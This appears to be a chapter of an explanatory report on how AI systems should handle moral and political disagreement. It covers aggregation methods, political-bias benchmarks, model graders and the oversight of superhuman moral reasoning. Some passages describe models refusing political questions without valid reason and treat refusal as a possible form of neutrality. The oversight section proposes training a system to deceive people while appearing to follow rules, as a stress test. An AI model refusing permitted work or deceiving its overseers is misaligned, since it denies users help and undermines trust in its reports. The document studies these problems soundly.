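People who agree about all the facts may still disagree about claim 4. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, imagines an all-purpose decision system and asks what it should do when the people affected by its decisions disagree morally. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, the system should try to find out who is right. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, it should look for a fair compromise. But suppose Emma thinks that she and Fred are obliged to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they aren't, though both would love to go away. It is unclear whether the system should try to find out who is right or look for a fair compromise.

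The system could apply a moral theory, such as the utilitarian theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being. The strongest objection is that people often disagree about which theory to choose, so the designer would be imposing her own. She could instead look for principles that everybody accepts, such as human rights, or that everybody would accept if they did not know their own position in society. Robinson replies that people often don't agree on enough to settle the case, and that they can dispute both what they would hypothetically accept and why it should bind them.

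Alternatively, the system could combine people's views by voting or averaging. Robinson reports that AI researchers currently favour compromises of this kind. The main objection is that a fair procedure can produce a terrible result. If most of the voters are prejudiced, a compromise on case B will give the prejudice most of the weight. Majority voting can also produce an incoherent set of opinions, even if every voter is consistent, as Snoswell and colleagues warn. Suppose three raters will call buying factory-farmed meat wrong only if they think both that animal suffering matters a great deal and that the farms cause a lot of it:

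| | Does animal suffering matter a great deal? | Do the farms cause a lot of it? | Is buying the meat wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the three raters accept each reason, but most reject the conclusion that all three think would follow from both. A developer who collects only verdicts would train the model to answer "no", while one who collects views on the reasons would train it to answer "yes".

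The remaining option is to treat the disagreement as evidence. The system uses people's views to estimate how likely each moral position is to be correct, then chooses the action with the best expected moral value. In an invented example, the system gives the claim in case A a 30% chance of being right. Buying the meat does 100 units of moral damage if the claim is right, and abstaining loses five units of harmless pleasure if it is wrong. The expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30 for buying and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 for abstaining, so the system advises people to abstain even though it estimates that the claim is probably wrong.

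The problem is that the result depends on the inputs. Alice and Bob can agree to walk to the cinema and try the door, but Robinson points out that people who disagree morally often also disagree about what would count as good evidence. The stakes are also hard to estimate. A doctrine with a 1% chance of being right and 10,000 units at stake has an expected loss of 100, which would outweigh everything in the example above.

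Robinson proposes choosing whichever method has the least moral risk, meaning the chance of going morally wrong and how bad it would be. She admits that this doesn't favour any method in general, because a careful vote may be safer than a careless estimate of probabilities, or the reverse. People can also disagree about the method, and about how to settle that disagreement, so designers have to start without complete agreement. Her argument assumes that moral facts exist. If they don't, she says, compromise may be the only method that makes sense. Premise 1 of the argument from no moral facts would therefore limit the available methods even though the argument fails, because a system can't estimate the probability that a moral view is correct if no moral view can be.

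### Scoring the reasoning

In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar suggest that assessors should focus less on verdicts and more on how a model reaches them. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 52 compared models' judgements with a reference answer, while only 27 evaluated the quality of the reasoning. They think reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems, so there is no ground truth for a model to match except in extreme cases.

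Snoswell and colleagues want a model to meet the standard that people in a diverse society expect of each other. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should give adequate reasons for them, it should treat similar situations consistently, and its mistakes should be reasonable. To score the reasons, they propose breaking a justification into steps and comparing the model with expert humans at each step. The model would have to identify the morally relevant features of the situation, connect them to reasons and reach a sensible conclusion by a valid argument. They want assessors to do this for several moral theories, since there is no definitive way to choose among them.

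They also want harder tests. In nearly all the papers, the experimenter had already picked out the morally relevant details of each scenario. They counted only one paper that made models find those details in raw information. None of the papers checked whether a model's stated reasons had produced its verdict. This matters for case B because the model can give fluent reasons on request, and an assessor who scored only the text might give high marks to a rationalisation.

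Some standards of good reasoning are close to neutral. A farmer and a vegan can agree that the conclusion of case A follows from its four claims, and that a model has misquoted a study of pigs. They may still disagree about whether claim 4 is an adequate reason. Logic won't settle that, and expert graders may not either. Someone who thinks scripture decides moral questions may regard a divine command as the best reason there is, while a panel of secular philosophers may give it no marks. The survey found that almost all the theoretical frameworks in the papers came from Western traditions.

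The "acceptable range" is even less neutral, and the assessment in case B depends mostly on it. Somebody has to decide that the racial doctrine falls outside that range. Snoswell and colleagues draw on the American philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people in pluralistic societies should aim to cooperate. Many people share that aim, but it is still a moral and political one, and a person who values obedience to the true faith above cooperation would reject it. Scoring each step is still better than scoring verdicts, because it shows the farmer and the vegan that they disagree about claim 4 and not about the pigs.

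### Consistency when values conflict

Most of these methods rely on consistency in some way. Philosophers often use a method called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until they fit together. But Queloz argues that the truth about values may not fit together.

Queloz begins with a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that true statements form a web that lies don't fit into. Queloz distinguishes consistency from coherence. Truths are consistent if they don't contradict each other, and coherent if they also support each other, so that people can infer some of them from others. For example, anyone who knows that Paris is west of Prague can infer that Prague is east of Paris. In principle, a model could use such connections to fill gaps in its training data and correct mistakes, just as a detective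 exposes a false alibi by comparing it with everything else she knows.

Queloz doubts that this works for values. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict, often with no common unit or fixed order of priority to settle the conflict. Suppose a dying friend asks whether her novel is any good, and it isn't. Telling her would be honest but unkind. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is mistaken, but someone who chooses kindness here hasn't discovered that honesty was irrelevant, and may reasonably regret the lie. Queloz therefore criticises Feng and colleagues' 2024 attempt to extract moral requirements from a language model, because they filtered the requirements for consistency. If the real requirements conflict, the filter removes some of them.

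Pluralism is controversial. Utilitarians think that a single measure can settle every such conflict, and followers of Immanuel Kant tend to say that the duty which gives way was only an apparent one. Queloz also seems to overstate the inconsistency. "Honesty counts in favour of telling her" and "kindness counts against telling her" can both be true. A contradiction would arise only if, all things considered, she both should and should not be told. His point about coherence is stronger, because nobody can work out how much kindness matters from knowing how much honesty does.

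Consistency is still a useful test of a model's overall verdicts. If a model recommends honesty to one user and kindness to another when only the friend's name differs, its verdicts are inconsistent. If the other friend is healthy and about to spend her savings on publishing the novel, the different advice may be justified. But assessors shouldn't penalise a model for acknowledging that values conflict, or reward one that always gives the same advice because it ignores kindness. In case A, calling factory farming a serious wrong is consistent with saying that farming families would lose something valuable if it ended.

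## Testing whether a machine is fair to people who disagree

A company can check whether a model treats political opponents consistently, just as it can check for consistency across similar cases. If a model writes a rousing speech for one party and a limp one for the other, it has treated someone unfairly, whichever party is right. AI companies like to test for this kind of fairness because it seems to avoid the problem that every assessment of a contested output takes a side. They can judge how a model treats people who disagree without judging who is right.

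Researchers test whether a model is fair to people who disagree in three main ways. They compare the help it gives to opposing sides, ask users which side an answer favours, or look for an answer that opposing sides approve of about equally. All three improve on an older method, the political quiz.

### Why a political quiz is a weak test

The Political Compass, an online quiz from 2001, has 62 statements with four possible answers each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It converts the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one running from the economic left to the economic right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers who give the quiz to language models usually find them on the libertarian left.

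Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested how much this result depends on how the researcher asks. They gave the quiz to eight models in 14 languages, and for each version of each model they sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and option order. Most models still leaned to the libertarian left on average. But changing the language often moved the coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and the wording of the instructions and the answer format also affected them. A view is a stable tendency, so the general lean of the larger models counts as a view, but the exact coordinates from a single run do not.

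A model can also get a political score without responding to the political content of the questions. The first option is normally "strongly disagree", and a model that always chose it would score about +4.36 on the social scale, which looks clearly authoritarian. A model that answered at random would score near the centre on average and look moderate. The smallest model in the study seems to have done something close to this. Its answers pointed towards the libertarian left 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, compared with about 70% for the largest model in the same family. Describing the small model as centrist would therefore be misleading, because its answers probably reflect a failure to respond to the questions.

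Even a model that responds sensibly to every statement and scores zero is not obviously neutral. Debevc and colleagues point out that the statements are 25 years old and that the centre of the scale may not match average opinion in any particular country. The format is also artificial, since few people ask a chatbot to choose between four levels of agreement. When the team let models answer in their own words before choosing, the coordinates shifted.

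### Giving both sides the same help

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of even-handedness, which means giving opposing requests the same depth, engagement and quality of argument. The test uses paired prompts, such as a request for an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy and a request for one in favour of the Republicans'. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, graded the replies on whether the tested model had helped both sides equally well, acknowledged opposing perspectives, or refused. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score.

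On the main measure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the top four as about equal. The models acknowledged opposing perspectives much less often, with Claude Opus 4.1 doing so most, in 46% of its replies. A low figure isn't necessarily a fault, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want it to include the other side's case.

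Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, ran Anthropic's public set of paired requests on newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 53%. Grok 4 had earlier scored 96%, but the two Grok figures may not be comparable, because Anthropic tested Grok 4 with xAI's standing instructions in place, and such instructions can noticeably change the result.

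The main advantage of paired prompts is that evaluators don't have to know which healthcare policy is better. But this also means that two equally misleading essays could get a perfect score.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that scores single answers instead of pairs. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. On border policy, for example, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, a charged liberal one mentions "racist border militarization", and a charged conservative one says that "our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded each answer for five kinds of bias:

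- User invalidation: the answer dismisses the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: the answer echoes and amplifies the user's political stance.
- Personal political expression: the model presents a political opinion as its own.
- Asymmetric coverage: the answer emphasises one side although there are several legitimate viewpoints and the user didn't ask for only one.
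- Political refusal: the model declines to answer without a valid reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's models showed little bias on neutral or slightly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal questions had the largest effect. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

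OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it was aiming for, and even these didn't score zero. Either the writers fell short of their own standard or the grader penalises some harmless features. Either way, a score is meaningful only when compared with other scores.

OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of political bias, but most of the answers counted have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 200 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 2% of political answers showed signs of bias.

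A model can also give both sides plenty of help and still slant its language. Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and to criticise Islam. The model listed ten charges against Christianity, including colonialism and hypocrisy. It declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and instead criticised particular laws, movements and interpretations, while stressing how much Muslims differ from one another.

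The team built 50 pairs of this kind, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. They used a model to check for 38 techniques of slanted writing, including adding caveats for one side only. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for symmetrical framing, although it had scored 90% on Anthropic's test. The two percentages aren't on the same scale, because Phan and colleagues averaged a three-point grade (no bias, slight bias or frequent bias). Still, a model can evidently do well on one test and badly on the other.

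Phan and colleagues also scored how helpful the answers were, because a model that hedges every answer can have symmetrical framing without giving anybody much help. A model that adopts whatever slant the user asks for helps everybody, but all its answers are slanted. When the team gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, symmetry rose and helpfulness fell by about the same amount.

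Training worked better than instructions. Training on about 1,000 prompts raised a small open model's symmetry score from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. The training rewarded answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample. Another model wrote both samples, and if they are lopsided, the midpoint will be lopsided too.

Each of these pairs is a fair test only if its two subjects deserve the same treatment, which people can dispute. An accurate essay on Reagan's economic record, for example, won't match an accurate one on Obama's. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using invented events. In its scenarios, one country harms another by violating international law. The test then swaps the countries' names and leaves every other fact unchanged.

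All seven models in that study treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional countries or countries without notable recent conflicts, by 0.50 to 2.11 points on a 0-to-15 scale of unevenness. The comparison is necessary because the models' answers are erratic anyway, and changed substantially when only a prompt's opening sentence was reworded. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest unevenness score, partly because it refused to discuss either version of a scenario.

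### When one model grades another

All these tests use a model as the grader. A grader with a political lean may misjudge where the centre is, and a company's own grader may score the company's other models too highly.

Anthropic checked this by having other models grade some of the same replies. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while people in a similar test agreed on 85%. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, however. The six models' scores for even-handedness average about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

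The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of replies in which one did little more than say the issue was complex, or in which one side got clearly better arguments. Claude, the other grader, failed those pairs under the same instructions, so the instructions left open how equal the replies had to be.

Agreement between graders doesn't rule out a shared error either. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) asked three graders from different companies to place sample answers on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). On average, the graders put a left-leaning answer at 50.1, a right-leaning one at −62.3 and a balanced one at 15.5, and they hardly differed about the balanced one. They may have misplaced the centre, or the answer may have leaned slightly left, and we can't tell which from their agreement.

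Abboud and colleagues ran more convincing checks. Two people graded 50 pairs of answers without seeing the model's grades. On the pairs the researchers picked at random, the two people's agreement with each other was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The main grader's agreement with them was 0.69. On the full sample, which included pairs picked for disagreement, the figures were 0.75 and 0.50.

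The team also hid the countries' names from the grader. Its scores barely changed, so bias against particular countries can't explain much of the result. But it is much harder to hide which side an essay on gun control takes.

Model graders therefore seem good enough for comparing models on average, provided that people regularly check a sample.

### Asking users which side an answer favours

A company can also ask the people a model is supposed to treat fairly whether its answers seem slanted. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had people read models' answers and say whether the answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. According to Khetan and Khetan, more than 10,000 Americans took part, and they perceived nearly all of the 24 models as significantly left-leaning.

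This is good evidence of how Americans see the models, and a company that wants customers in both parties has reason to care. It is weaker evidence about the models themselves. People with strong opinions tend to see even balanced coverage as biased against them, which researchers call the hostile media effect. If Democrats saw a Republican slant in an answer and Republicans saw a Democratic one, the average perceived slant could be zero even though everyone thought the answer was unfair. An accurate answer can also seem slanted. If a tax cut widened the deficit, stating this may seem to favour the party that opposed the cut.

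Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, add that an answer can have no slant yet satisfy nobody, as when a model refuses to discuss the subject. They also think parties are too crude a way to divide people. In their survey, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether people were liberal or conservative in general. An answer about the death penalty can therefore be unfair to people on one side of that issue without favouring either party.

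### The answer with the most equal approval

Stray and colleagues divide people by their position on the issue itself and look for an answer that both sides like as much as possible. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) had already proposed this approach, called maximum equal approval. Stray based it on Wikipedia's policy that the main parties to a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately.

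Let *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> be the average approval that an answer gets from each of the two sides. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other available answer does better with one side without doing worse with the other. Among the answers on the frontier, the rule selects the one with the smallest gap between the sides, |*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>|. Without the restriction to the frontier, the rule could select an answer that everybody hates, because its gap is also zero.

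The team's average scores can illustrate the rule. Participants said how far they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and the team converted their replies to numbers, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree". A score of 0.68 means that the average reply was slightly below "agree" (0.75), not that 68% of people approved.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | On the frontier? |
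|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | No |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | Yes |

A default answer is what a model writes without special instructions. GPT wrote the balanced answers on request, with one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Grok's default has a tiny gap but isn't on the frontier, because both sides prefer the balanced answer. The balanced answer has the smallest gap of the other three, so the rule selects it. Stray and colleagues apply the rule to each issue separately instead of to averages, which can hide opposite leans on different issues.

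The gap is only one way to measure imbalance. Suppose answer X gets 0.60 from conservatives and 0.66 from liberals, while answer Y gets 0.80 and 0.62. Both are on the frontier. X has the smaller gap, but Y's less satisfied side gives it 0.62, compared with 0.60 for X. Choosing between them is a value judgement about whether equality matters more than the approval of the less satisfied side. Stray and colleagues found, however, that the choice of measure made little difference to their results.

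Their dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings by 7,434 Americans. It covers 20 issues that divide the US public, such as abortion, gun control and deportation. For each issue, the team collected ten questions ranging from neutral to strongly charged, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, and obtained eight answers to each question. Five were default answers from different companies' models, and GPT wrote the other three on request, one for each side and one balanced. Participants stated their own position on an issue and then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it.

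People on opposite sides of an issue often approved of the same answer. On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues, and the rule selected it for 12. The default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama were more popular with liberals on average, while Grok's leaned left on some issues and right on others. Answers to charged questions got lower scores, which fits OpenAI's finding that such questions lead to more bias.

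On average, each side's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% below its approval of an answer that argued its own case. But the gap was 26% among conservatives on abortion, and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger gaps to people who object to the other side's view being included at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Such people aren't necessarily closed-minded, because someone who believes that abortion kills a child may feel about a balanced answer much as most people would feel about a balanced answer on slavery.

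The results for single issues are less certain than the averages. For each issue, each type of answer was rated by about 186 people, or 93 per side if the sides were equal in size. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between the sides would have a standard error of about 0.04. A gap of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance, and so could some of the rule's selections.

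### When the evidence favours one side

A test of fairness can encourage false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence strongly supports one of them. Suppose a company added a pair of prompts to its test, one asking for the evidence that vaccines cause autism and the other for the evidence that they don't. Anthropic's grader rewards similar strength of evidence in both replies, so a model could score well only by exaggerating the weak case or understating the strong one. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate, and to offer multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but the even-handedness score doesn't measure accuracy.

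OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where there are several "legitimate" viewpoints. This avoids penalising one-sided coverage of vaccines, but somebody has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate.

The problem is worse if accuracy and political lean are connected. Phan and colleagues cite *On the Relationship Between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay et al., 2024), which found that training models to be truthful pushes them to the left. Phan and colleagues conclude that developers need to correct the lean afterwards. Whether developers should do so depends on where the lean comes from. Suppose that, on 100 disputed factual claims, the evidence supports the left 60 times and the right 40 times. An accurate model would side with the left 60 times, and a developer who reduced that to 50 would make it wrong about at least ten.

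But accuracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. According to Khetan and Khetan, Fulay and colleagues examined reward models, which score another model's answers during training. One test statement was that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights and protections as other citizens. That is a value judgement, which facts alone can't establish, however widely people accept it. If training on facts makes a reward model favour left-leaning value judgements, the model has probably learned to associate factual writing with left-leaning values. In principle, a developer could correct that without making the model less accurate.

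Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and avoided purely factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They still expect maximum equal approval to favour accuracy, because each side would object to misleading arguments from the other, but they say this needs testing. They may well be right when each side looks for the other's errors.

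The rule doesn't work when both sides make the same error. Suppose both wrongly believe that crime is rising. An answer that agrees with them gets 0.70 from each side, and an answer that corrects them gets 0.60. Both answers have a gap of zero, but only the false one is on the frontier, so the rule selects it.

### Who counts as a side

Stray concedes that it would be tiresome if a model hedged whenever someone asked about the shape of the earth. He wants answers to represent only significant positions, mainly meaning those that many people hold. Stray and colleagues later suggested a formal version, in which an answer has room for *k* sides and every like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population is entitled to representation, regardless of how plausible its position is. The threshold is half the population for two sides and 10% for ten.

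In case A, the model tells users that buying factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong. If enough people agree, maximum equal approval would replace this with an answer that gives both their reasons and the farmers'. The companies' tests would also count against the original answer, because OpenAI's grader penalises a model for presenting a political opinion as its own, and Anthropic doesn't want Claude to volunteer political opinions. These objections apply whether or not the claim is true.

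Case B, the claim that one ethnic group deserves less moral concern, is harder for this approach. If 2% of people believe it, an answer that presents two sides can leave it out, but if half the population does, a balanced answer would give it a sympathetic paragraph and describe the disagreement as reasonable. How the claim is treated would therefore depend on how common the prejudice is, which has no bearing on whether it is justified.

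Giving the two sides equal weight wouldn't necessarily protect the people the doctrine demeans, because they are on the same side as everyone else who rejects it. If they make up 5% of that side and rate an answer 0, while the others rate it 0.70, the side's average is still 0.665.

Stray and colleagues reply that if many people hold a dangerous belief, leaving it out of a model's answers won't make it disappear, and a faction that feels excluded may turn against democracy. They would make exceptions, for instance for incitement to imminent violence. Stray says the approach is fair because the people who hold the views have equal dignity, even if the views aren't equally good.

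This argument gives a model good reason to describe the doctrine accurately and treat its believers with courtesy, but little reason to present the doctrine as a reasonable option, especially since the doctrine denies the equal dignity the argument depends on.

Swapping names works better on case B. A researcher could replace one ethnic group with another and leave everything else the same, as Abboud and colleagues did with countries. The model's verdict would change, revealing the prejudice. This test relies on the widely shared premise that ethnicity alone doesn't affect how much a person matters, and that premise is no less plausible in a society where the prejudice is common.

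A survey can also leave out the people an answer is about. One issue in PARETO is whether teenagers should be allowed to work longer hours, but Prolific, the platform that supplied the participants, accepts only adults.

In a more extreme example, slaveholders and merchants dispute how far the law should restrict the sale of enslaved people. Answer X treats this purely as a question of trade and gets 0.70 from both groups. Answer Y includes the enslaved people's own case and gets 0.50 from both. X would win if only slaveholders and merchants were surveyed. But the enslaved people, if asked, would give X 0.05 and Y 0.55. With all three groups in the survey, the largest gap between groups would be 0.65 for X and 0.05 for Y, so the rule would select Y.

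Some critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal parties alike preserves the power of the stronger one. Stray and colleagues answer that their rule gives a small side as much weight as a large one, that a source that favours one side will lose the other, and that people often disagree about who has the power. But the extra weight helps only minorities that take part in the survey and form a side of their own, neither of which the animals in case A can do.

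### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Fisher and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible But Here Is How to Approximate It*. The case for impossibility is strong, because every answer leaves some things out, puts something first and uses some words instead of others. Each of these choices can favour a side even if every sentence is true.

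Refusing to answer avoids most of these choices, and Stray and colleagues credit Fisher and colleagues with suggesting that refusal may be a valid form of neutrality. But refusal leaves users with whatever they believed before, which favors whichever side is currently dominant. Stray rejects the idea of training a model so that talking to it never changes anyone's politics, because such a model would have to withhold good evidence from anyone who might find it persuasive.

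Some answers are much less partisan than others, even if perfect neutrality is impossible. The gap in approval was 0.12 for GPT's default answers and 0.01 for the balanced ones, and a company can reasonably prefer the smaller gap.

The methods can give different results, so it is less clear what the company would be approximating. Two one-sided essays can be even-handed as a pair, but anyone who reads only one will notice a slant. A balanced answer on abortion may favour neither party and still get a quarter less approval from conservatives than an answer on their side would. A company can therefore look fairer than it is by reporting only its best result.

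None of these methods would show that one side had turned out to be right. If somebody found a conclusive argument for the claim in case A, a model could still write equally good essays for and against the claim, and users could still see no slant in its answers. Approval would change only as people heard and accepted the argument. Somebody would have to examine the argument itself to find out whether it was sound.

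## Checking a moral conclusion that the judge cannot verify

An argument is hardest to check when its author reasons better than the person checking it. Suppose a future model is much better than any philosopher at finding hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and it reaches a moral conclusion that nearly everybody finds repugnant. The model may have discovered something, or its training may have gone wrong. Either way, people would see a shocking claim with a long, fluent argument that they can't fault. AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

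A beginner watching two chess masters has a similar difficulty. When one of them gives up a queen, she can't tell a brilliant sacrifice from a blunder. But she can wait for the result and look up how each player did in their last hundred games, so she can find out who is better without understanding the moves. Ethics may have no comparable result, because even if moral realists are right that there is a true answer, no event will reveal it. The comparison also understates what people know about ethics. A beginner has no useful opinion about a queen sacrifice, but almost everyone can recognise some moral conclusions as absurd and reasonably count them against the system that reached them.

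Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 repugnant conclusions is true, and that the model endorses 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Out of 10,000 such conclusions, it would endorse 90 true ones and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of those it endorsed would be true. If it endorsed just 0.5% of the false ones, that share would rise to about 65%. People would therefore need to know how often the model endorses false conclusions, but in ethics nobody has an answer key for counting them.

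### Why high ratings don't settle it

The easiest substitute for an answer key is to ask people whether the model's moral advice is good. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar preference among 299 American adults who didn't know which moral evaluations came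 from GPT-4 and which from people.

These studies are good evidence of how the advice comes across. But "correct" here means that a rater thought the advice was correct, and the raters had no answer key either. They could only compare the advice with their own moral beliefs and with how careful advice usually sounds. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the model's advantage to its style and notes that the human answers in that study came from university undergraduates. Appiah is a much stronger comparison than undergraduates, but style could have affected those ratings too. Developers also train models to give answers that raters like, so high ratings from new raters are roughly what the training should produce.

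Ratings are least useful for repugnant conclusions, because most raters already believe they are false. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) draws a comparison with arithmetic, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. If we measure a system by its agreement with the judges, we cannot show that it is better than they are.

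### Choosing reasoners by their record

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, proposed a different approach in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast. His idea is to find out which ways of reasoning work on questions with known answers, and then to use them on the others:

1. Write rules of reasoning in plain language. One rule might be to ask whether an argument would still seem convincing if the political parties in it changed places.
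2. Have AI systems follow different sets of rules on questions whose answers are knowable, and compare how well they do.
3. Choose a successful set that is as small and simple as possible, because somebody could hide the answers they want in a very long rulebook.
4. Train a system to deceive people while appearing to follow the rules, and improve the rules until it fails.
5. Apply the rules to questions that nobody can check.

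Shulman's best example of a rule that works comes from science, where some journals agree to publish studies before anyone knows the results. By his account, only about half the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them, but studies accepted this way do much better because the researchers can't adjust their hypothesis to fit the data. Scientists could learn that the rule works without agreeing in advance about what any particular study should find.

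He would also test the rules on hard questions about the past, such as whether a system with only the data available in 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics. He acknowledges that history supplies few such tests that are independent. If developers correct a system's answers about quantum mechanics, for example, they also give it a strong hint about nuclear weapons.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog describes a version with several superintelligent systems. Each would have its own "epistemic constitution", a set of rules on, for example, how far to trust intuitions and how to weigh simplicity against fit with the data. The systems would compete in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and people would then put moral questions to the winner or pool the answers of the best few.

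The main objection is that skill may not carry over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. As Bentham's Bulldog concedes, science may mostly reward simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may depend on starting from the right intuitions. There is some evidence that moral reasoning is a separate skill. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. Models' scores on these criteria were almost unrelated to their popularity with users or their results in mathematics, coding and general reasoning (correlations between −0.245 and 0.216). But the results cover only 14 models, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

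The moral scores may also be misleading. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write criteria, as the philosophers had. Three leading models' lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, although the same models' ordinary answers had covered only 68% to 72%. So the models recognised many considerations that they hadn't mentioned in those answers. Yet a very small model's list covered 81%, which suggests that listing considerations takes little skill. Deciding how much each one matters is harder, and a long list doesn't show that a model can do it.

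Bentham's Bulldog answered this objection by saying that success in every checkable field is about as much assurance as people can hope for. A reader commenting on the essay at Forethought replied that people can also ask whether the rules are plausible for ethics, and adjust for how ethics differs from science. Bentham's Bulldog then suggested adding moral questions that people are already confident they can answer. That would help expose a system that approves of torture, but it can't settle the questions on which informed people disagree.

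Shulman has a better reply for disputes that rest partly on factual errors or bad logic, as many moral positions do. A system with an excellent record on facts and logic should be good at finding these errors. For example, people who wanted to keep women out of a profession used to argue that women didn't want to enter it, but Shulman notes that this left no reason for the ban. When the interviewer asked which current controversy AI might resolve, Shulman hesitated to name one because any example would offend somebody. He expects every political, philosophical and religious outlook to lose something as AI resolves such disputes.

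### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a method in which human philosophers first grade AI systems' philosophical reasoning, and developers modify the systems to earn higher grades. If philosophers can recognise work somewhat better than their own, this should eventually produce systems that reason a little better than they do. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. At every step, graders judge the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with the conclusion, although they may still treat a sufficiently absurd conclusion as a sign of bad reasoning.

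The method works only if recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Derek Parfit, a British philosopher whose work many people can admire but few could match. Another reader at Forethought replied that this advantage was "not at all obvious". It probably exists when the gap in ability is small, since a good student can often see that her teacher's objection is better than her own. But it has to persist at every step of the ladder, including steps far above any human being.

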